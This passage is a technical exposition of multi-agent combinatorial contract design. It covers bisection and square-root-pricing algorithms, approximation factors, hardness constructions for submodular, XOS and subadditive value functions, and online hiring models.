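A platform with a million workers needs a method whose number of queries grows with log n instead of n. If f is symmetric and submodular, bisection finds the feasible team with the highest welfare. As the team grows, its total cost rises while m(k) stays the same or falls, so the total share rises. The feasible sizes are therefore all those from one up to some maximum.

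Aharoni and colleagues also prove that welfare has a single peak. The largest feasible size is always the best. In a feasible team, the last agent adds at least as much value as the whole team costs, and so at least his own cost, so welfare never falls as the team grows to that size. Testing whether a size is feasible takes two value queries, f(k) and f(k−1). With a million agents, about 20 tests are enough.

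Bisection can fail for the principal's own utility, which may have several peaks. On the telephone helpline, she keeps 89.4, 88, 90.2 and 91.2 with teams of one, two, three and four people. She can still get close to the best utility by checking a sparse list of team sizes. If the best size is k and the list contains a size k′ about 1 per cent smaller, the team of k′ is worth at least k′/k times as much and needs no larger total share, so she keeps about 99 per cent of the best utility. For a million agents, a list with gaps of 1 per cent has about 1,000 sizes.

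### A search for symmetric XOS functions

Under an XOS function, there can be gaps between feasible team sizes. The forklift team can have one or three workers but not two, so testing one size doesn't establish whether larger or smaller sizes are feasible. For agents with the same cost c, Aharoni and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing f with a curve that f can cross from below only at a feasible size.

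1. Find the largest size n′ with f(n′) ≥ c·n′². Every feasible size meets this condition, by the size limit for hidden effort. If k meets it, so does k−1, because f(k−1) ≥ f(k)·(k−1)/k ≥ ck(k−1) ≥ c(k−1)². The sizes that meet it therefore run from 1 to n′ without a gap, and bisection finds n′. No feasible team is worth more than f(n′).
2. Define a curve b that equals f at n′ and rises by exactly ck at each size k:

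   b(k) = f(n′) − c·[(k+1) + (k+2) + … + n′].

3. Look for a size k where f is below b at k−1 but not at k. Between these sizes f rises by more than ck, so m(k) > ck and a team of k is feasible. If n′ is at least 2, there is always such a size, because f starts below b at size zero and meets it at n′.
4. Find it by bisection. At each step, test the middle of the interval and keep the half in which f starts below b and ends on or above it.

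The team found has welfare f(k) − ck, which is at least b(k) − ck = b(k−1) ≥ b(0). Since c·n′² is at most f(n′), b(0) is at least (½ − 1/(2n′))·f(n′). The principal therefore gets nearly half of the best feasible welfare when n′ is large, an approximation factor of 2 + o(1).

The method performs close to its worst on the ten-agent sequence that runs from 112 to 220. If each agent has a cost of 2, n′ is 10 and b(k) = 110 + k² + k, which equals f at every size from one to ten. The bisection tests sizes 5, 2 and 1 and ends with a single agent, for a welfare of 110. The team of all ten agents is also feasible and would give a welfare of 200.

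A steeper curve works for a principal who cares about her own utility. If the curve starts at half of n′ and rises by 2ck at each size, the team found needs a total share of at most ½. By the same calculation, she keeps at least about f(n′)/8, again with about log n queries.

### One hidden size

No method with far fewer than n value queries can guarantee a better factor than 2 for symmetric XOS functions. Aharoni and colleagues prove this with a slightly altered version of the same sequence,

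f(k) = k² + (1−ε)k + n² + n,

where ε is tiny and each agent has a cost of 2. From the second agent on, m(k) is 2k − ε, just less than the 2k that a team of k needs. Only a single agent is feasible, and he creates a welfare of about n².

Now suppose f is higher by ε at one secret size k* near n. The last agent in a team of k* then adds exactly 2k*, so the team is feasible and creates welfare of about 2n². The other values of f reveal nothing about k*. With a million agents and k* in the top 1 per cent of sizes, there are 10,000 candidates for k*. A principal who makes 100 queries has at most a 1 per cent chance of finding k*, and otherwise gets little more than half of the best welfare.

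The example relies on teams that are only slightly infeasible. If a sponsor let the shares add up to 1.001, teams of every size would be feasible for small enough ε, and she could hire everyone.

### Additive functions when agents differ

When agents differ, finding the principal's best team among the 2ⁿ possible teams is NP-hard even for additive functions. Dütting and colleagues show this with a list of numbers that add up to W. For each number w, an agent adds w to the team's value at a cost of w²/W, so he needs a share of w/W. A team whose numbers add up to x leaves the principal x(1 − x/W), which is highest at x = W/2. Finding her best team therefore tells us whether the numbers can be split into two groups with equal sums, a classic NP-hard problem.

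The principal can still get as close to the best utility as she likes. With an additive value function, an agent needs the same share whoever else works, so she can round the agents' values to multiples of a small unit and, for each total value, find the team that reaches it with the smallest total share. She can do this by considering the agents one at a time, in time polynomial in n and 1/ε, where ε is the fraction of utility she is willing to lose.

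### Prices based on the square root of cost

With other functions, an agent's share depends on who else works. Dütting and colleagues found the first method that guarantees a constant fraction of the principal's best utility for submodular and XOS functions. It uses a demand query in which each agent's price is proportional to the square root of his cost.

Suppose for now that the principal knows the value y of her best team S*, though not its members, and that no single agent is worth more than a tiny fraction of y.

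1. She sets the price of agent i at pᵢ = ½√(cᵢ·y) and asks for the best set T at these prices. By the size limit for XOS functions, the square roots of the costs in S* add up to at most √y, so S* costs at most y/2 at these prices. T has at least as large a surplus as S*, so f(T) is at least y/2.
2. Every member of T adds at least his price, since otherwise T would be better without him.
3. The principal keeps at least half the value of a team U if every member adds at least √(2cᵢ·f(U)). To see why, write mᵢ for what agent i adds to U. Squaring and rearranging gives cᵢ/mᵢ ≤ mᵢ/(2f(U)). The left side is his share, and by the sum-of-marginals bound the right sides add up to at most ½.
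4. T may fail this test, because f(T) can be far larger than y. She therefore shrinks T to a group U worth between y/64 and y/32, in which everyone adds at least half as much as he did to T. Each member then adds at least ¼√(cᵢ·y) = √(2cᵢ·y/32), so U passes the test. She keeps at least half of y/64, which is y/128.

The 20 couriers each deliver parcels worth 20 at a cost of 1. The best team for the principal has ten couriers, so y is 200 and each courier's price is about 7. All 20 couriers are worth that price, but their shares add up to 1, so T leaves her nothing. The test in step 3 requires 20 to be at least √(2f(U)), which holds for teams worth up to 200, or at most ten couriers, so it would lead her to the best team. The general guarantee is much weaker because it allows for agents who add only half of their price.

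### Shrinking a team without ruining incentives

Step 4 uses what Dütting and colleagues call the scaling property of XOS functions. For any team T and any target value Ψ below f(T), there is a group U inside T such that

- f(U) is at least Ψ/2 and at most Ψ plus the value of the most valuable single member of T, and
- every member of U adds at least half as much to U as to T.

For submodular functions, the principal can remove team members in any order, because removing one never reduces what the others contribute. For XOS functions the order matters, because removing one member can reduce other members' contributions to zero, as in the forklift team.

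She first drops anyone whose departure does not lower the group's value. Then she repeatedly removes the member whose current contribution is smallest relative to his original contribution. Let V be the value of the last group worth more than Ψ. She continues removing members from that group until its value is V/2 or less. By the sum-of-marginals bound, the original contributions of the members removed in this stretch total at most V. Removing them lowers the value by at least V/2, so at least one of them was still contributing at least half of his original amount when he was removed. He had the smallest ratio in the group at that moment, so every other member was also contributing at least half of his original amount. U is the group just before his removal.

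In the ten-agent sequence, each agent adds 20 to the full team. Suppose the target is 125. Teams of four, three and two have values closest to it, but each member adds only 8, 6 and 4, respectively. The procedure skips these teams and stops at a single agent, who adds the team's full value of 112.

### Guessing the value of the best team

In practice the principal does not know y, and some agents may be worth a large part of it. At most one member of her best team must be paid more than half the value he produces when he works alone. Her best utility is therefore at most the value of the other members plus the most she can get from a single agent.

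In the method of Dütting and colleagues, the principal tries every agent alone, then runs the four steps on the remaining agents for a series of guesses at y. Each guess is a fixed multiple of the one before. She keeps the candidate that gives her the highest utility. With 1,000 agents, doubling the guess each time takes 12 demand queries and guarantees 1/514 of the best utility. Spacing the guesses more closely raises the guarantee towards 1/258.

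If f is submodular, value queries alone are enough, because known algorithms can use them to find a set nearly as good as the answer to a demand query. But the factor rises to 642.7. Aharoni and colleagues refined the method in 2024 and lowered the factors to 188 for XOS functions with demand queries and 468 for submodular functions with only value queries. Their guarantees hold even relative to the best feasible welfare.

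### From 258 to 3.287

In September 2026, Feldman and colleagues cut the factors for submodular functions to 3.287 with demand queries and 6.128 without, plus an error as small as the principal likes. They kept the square-root prices but set them at pᵢ = √(cᵢ·x) for an adjustable scale x. Under a submodular function, every member of the demand set still adds at least his price after others leave. His share cᵢ/mᵢ is then at most cᵢ/pᵢ = pᵢ/x, which is at most mᵢ/x. Adding up over a remaining group U gives a total share of at most f(U)/x, so the principal keeps at least

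(1 − f(U)/x)·f(U).

This is highest at f(U) = x/2, where it equals x/4. She therefore removes members from the demand set until its value is as close as possible to x/2.

The second improvement takes account of the total share t that the best team S* needs. The size limit becomes tighter when t is small, since the square roots of the costs in S* add up to at most √(t·f(S*)). A larger scale x is then safe. The largest x at which the demand set is certain to be worth x/2 is

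x = (√(t+2) − √t)² · f(S*).

If t is close to 0, x is about 2f(S*) and she keeps at least half of f(S*), a factor of 2. If t is ¼, x equals f(S*) and she is guaranteed a quarter of f(S*), while the best team would leave her three quarters, a factor of 3. This is the worst case when every agent is small, because for larger t the best team leaves her a smaller share. The increase from 3 to 3.287 comes from agents who are worth a large part of the total.

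She does not need to know t, because she can try a range of scales and every sensible cutoff for excluding agents whose cost is high relative to their value. In the courier example, a scale just below 400 makes the price just below 20, so the demand set contains all 20 couriers. Removing couriers until the value is 200 leaves the best team, which has ten couriers.

With value queries alone, the factor of 6.128 also improves the welfare guarantee. The welfare-utility gap is at most 5 for submodular functions, so the team found has at least about 1/31 of the best feasible welfare, up from 1/468. Aharoni and colleagues prove that no efficient algorithm with value queries can guarantee a welfare factor below e/(e−1), about 1.58, unless P = NP.

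The new argument relies on each member's contribution never falling when others leave, so it does not apply to XOS functions. For these, 188 appears to be the lowest published constant.

### Between additive and submodular

The table gives the best known factors for the principal's utility when agents differ. The last column gives factors that efficient algorithms cannot beat.

| Class of f | Value queries only | With demand queries | Limit |
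|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | as close to 1 as desired | as close to 1 as desired | exact optimum NP-hard |
| OXS, gross substitutes | 3.287 | 3.287 | a constant above 1, unless P = NP |
| Submodular | 6.128 | 3.287 | 1.42 with value queries only, unless P = NP; 1.03 with both |
| XOS | order n | 188 | order n^(1/6) with value queries only; 1.03 with both |
| Subadditive | order n | order √n | order √n |

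Demand queries make no difference to the first two rows, because for gross substitutes functions the greedy procedure can answer them using only value queries. But the best contract can be hard to find even when demand queries are easy to answer. When a single agent chooses among many actions, the principal can compute the best contract exactly for gross substitutes functions, as Feldman describes. Feldman and colleagues prove that with a team of agents, she cannot get arbitrarily close to the best contract in polynomial time for OXS functions unless P = NP.

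The problem is hard because agents can be reassigned when one leaves. Suppose a technician does a job worth 3, and a colleague does a job worth 1 but could do the technician's job at a value of 2. If the technician leaves, the colleague moves over and the team loses 2. Without the colleague, it would lose 3. Hiring the colleague therefore raises the technician's share by half, and with many jobs each hire can change the shares of several others. The proof uses this effect to encode Max-Cut, the problem of dividing the vertices of a graph into two sides with as many edges as possible between them. For each vertex, the principal hires one of two agents, and this choice determines the vertex's side. The other agents need the smallest total share when the cut is largest.

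Reassignment does not arise with weighted matroid rank functions. An example is a panel whose value is the total weight of its members, counting at most two people from any department. The principal's best team never needs a third person from one department, and f is additive on teams without one, so each agent's share is fixed. For limits by department, she can get as close as she likes to the optimum in time polynomial in n and 1/ε, where ε is the allowed error. She can also get as close as she likes for the whole class, but Feldman and colleagues prove that the running time cannot be polynomial in 1/ε.

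"Ultra" functions need not be submodular. A function is ultra if, for any two teams with the first no larger than the second, any member who is only in the first can swap places with someone who is only in the second without lowering the sum of the two teams' values. Every symmetric function is ultra, because swaps leave the team sizes unchanged. Demand queries are easy to answer for ultra functions too, but without submodularity this does little to help a principal who has to motivate a team. No algorithm that makes polynomially many queries can guarantee an approximation factor that grows more slowly than exponentially in n.

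### Two teams of equal value

The limit of 1.03 for submodular functions holds even if the principal has unlimited computing power, as long as she makes fewer than exponentially many queries. Dütting and colleagues hide a group T of k = n/5 agents. Every team of k or more agents is worth 1, and a smaller team of j agents is normally worth √(j/k), or slightly less if it contains more than half of T.

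T is thus worth no more than any other team of its size, but its value falls more when a member leaves. Each member of T adds about 0.59/k, while each member of an ordinary team of k adds about 0.5/k. With a cost of 1/(8k²) per agent, the principal must give the members of T a total share of 21 per cent, compared with 25 per cent for an ordinary team. The principal keeps about 0.79 with T and 0.75 with an ordinary team.

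A value query gives information about T only if the queried team contains more than half of T's members. A random team of k contains about a fifth of T's members, so the chance of finding a team with more than half shrinks exponentially with n. Demand queries do not help, because a few value queries are enough to answer each one.

With value queries only, a stronger limit of 1.42 holds unless P = NP. Dütting and colleagues credit it to a 2024 paper by Ezra, Feldman and Schlesinger, which also proves the limit of order n^(1/6) for XOS functions. That second proof relies on a small hidden group that is worth much more than a random team of its size, as in Feige's example with a million agents. A demand query would find the group easily, so the factor drops to a constant when the principal can make such queries.

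### A hidden team under a subadditive function

For subadditive functions, demand queries are no longer enough for the principal to find a good team. Dütting and colleagues start from a symmetric function in which a team of k agents is worth 3 + 2k/√n for k up to n/2. The next three agents add 1 each, and further agents add nothing. Each agent has a cost of 2/n. They then choose a random team T of n/2 + 1 agents and make it worth 1 more than the other teams of that size.

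With 10,000 agents, the hidden team has 5,001 members and each agent's cost is 0.0002.

| Team size | 1 | 99 | 5,000 | 5,001, not T | T |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value | 3.02 | 4.98 | 103 | 104 | 105 |
| Each member adds | 3.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 1 | 2 |
| Total share | 0.0001 | 0.99 | 50 | 1.0002 | 0.5001 |
| Principal's utility | 3.02 | 0.05 | −5,047 | −0.02 | 52.5 |

The extra 1 doubles what each member of T adds and halves the total share, so the principal keeps 52.5 by hiring T. Without T, the best she can do is hire one agent and keep 3.02. The ratio between the two is about 17 here and grows in proportion to √n.

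With a value query, she learns only whether the team she asked about is T, and there are more than 10³⁰⁰⁰ teams of that size. A demand query returns T only if the prices already come close to identifying it, with low prices for nearly all of its members and high prices for nearly everyone else. If two agents outside T each cost less than ½, adding both raises the value by 1 and costs less than 1, so T is not the best choice. If nine members of T each cost more than ¼, dropping them lowers the value by roughly 2.2 but saves more than that, so T is again not the best choice. Dütting and colleagues show that each demand query can rule out at most n²⁹ candidates, which is 10¹¹⁶ here.

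The function is also close to a symmetric submodular one. If the value stops rising at 3 + √n, f is concave in team size and differs from the function with the hidden team by at most 3 per cent for 10,000 agents. This percentage difference shrinks to zero as n grows, while the principal's loss grows without limit. Her loss depends on the contributions of T's members, who each add 2 under the function with the hidden team and nothing under the submodular one.

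*Sources of Complexity in Multi-Agent Combinatorial Contracts* (November 2026) gives an algorithm that achieves an approximation factor of order √n with value and demand queries, so this limit is tight. With value queries alone, the principal can still find the best single agent. If the value function is subadditive, hiring that agent always gives her at least 1/n of the optimum.

The problem is harder still when agents complement each other. For supermodular functions, no efficient algorithm guarantees any constant factor unless P = NP, even with both kinds of query. The November 2026 paper shows that the problem can be hard even with two agents. If they can only work or shirk, they form just four possible teams, but the paper lets each agent choose among many actions. In that setting, no efficient deterministic algorithm guarantees any finite factor for supermodular functions unless P =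 NP. The same two-agent setting also rules out arbitrarily close approximation for gross substitutes functions.

### Hiring before everyone has arrived

All these methods let the principal see the whole pool of agents before she makes an offer. *Online Multi-Agent Contracts*, from August 2026, studies a principal who must decide as agents arrive in a known order, each available with a known probability. When an agent arrives, she offers him a share that she cannot later change. Once everyone has arrived, the agents decide whether to work. The paper compares her expected utility with that of a principal who knows in advance which agents will be available.

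For submodular functions the principal can secure a constant fraction of the optimum. If some single agent is likely to be nearly as good as the best team, she has to decide when to stop waiting for a better one. Otherwise she sets square-root prices and hires each agent who adds more than his price to the value of the team so far. She cannot shrink the team afterwards, so she stops hiring when its value reaches a threshold.

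Later hires can lower an earlier agent's contribution until his share no longer covers his cost. To allow for this, the principal offers each agent twice the share he would need in the team at the time he is hired. If an agent still shirks, he would add less than half as much to the value of the working agents as he added to the team when he was hired. Shirking therefore reduces the hired team's value by at most half.

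This tolerance for some free-riding is essential. Suppose each agent must decide on the spot, and his share must be enough to motivate him no matter who joins later. The principal then cannot hire a late arrival who would make an earlier one redundant, so she must choose between many small early contributions and a few large late ones. Even for submodular functions, her loss can be of order log n / (log log n)².

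No online method guarantees a constant factor for XOS functions, even when agents decide at the end whether to work. In the paper's example there are √n groups of √n agents, and the value is the largest number of agents working in any one group. A principal who knows who will turn up hires the group with the most agents present. Online, she has to decide whether to back a group when its first member arrives. Agents in a group that turns out to be small do not work, but they still hold their shares, so she can afford to back only a few groups. The group with the most agents present is likely not to be among them.

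The principal's loss in this example is of order log log n / log log log n. With natural logarithms, this expression rises only from about 2.7 for a million agents to about 2.8 for a trillion. The result rules out a constant factor in principle, but the proven loss would hardly differ between a small platform and a very large one.

The best possible factor is known exactly or within narrow bounds for some simpler functions. It is 2 when a team's value is that of its best member, and at least 9/4 for additive functions. The paper also describes a concurrent model in which the principal does not know when arrivals will stop. She may dismiss agents along the way but not rehire them, and she sets the shares only at the end. In that model the best deterministic factor for additive functions is 2, and again no policy achieves a constant factor for XOS functions.
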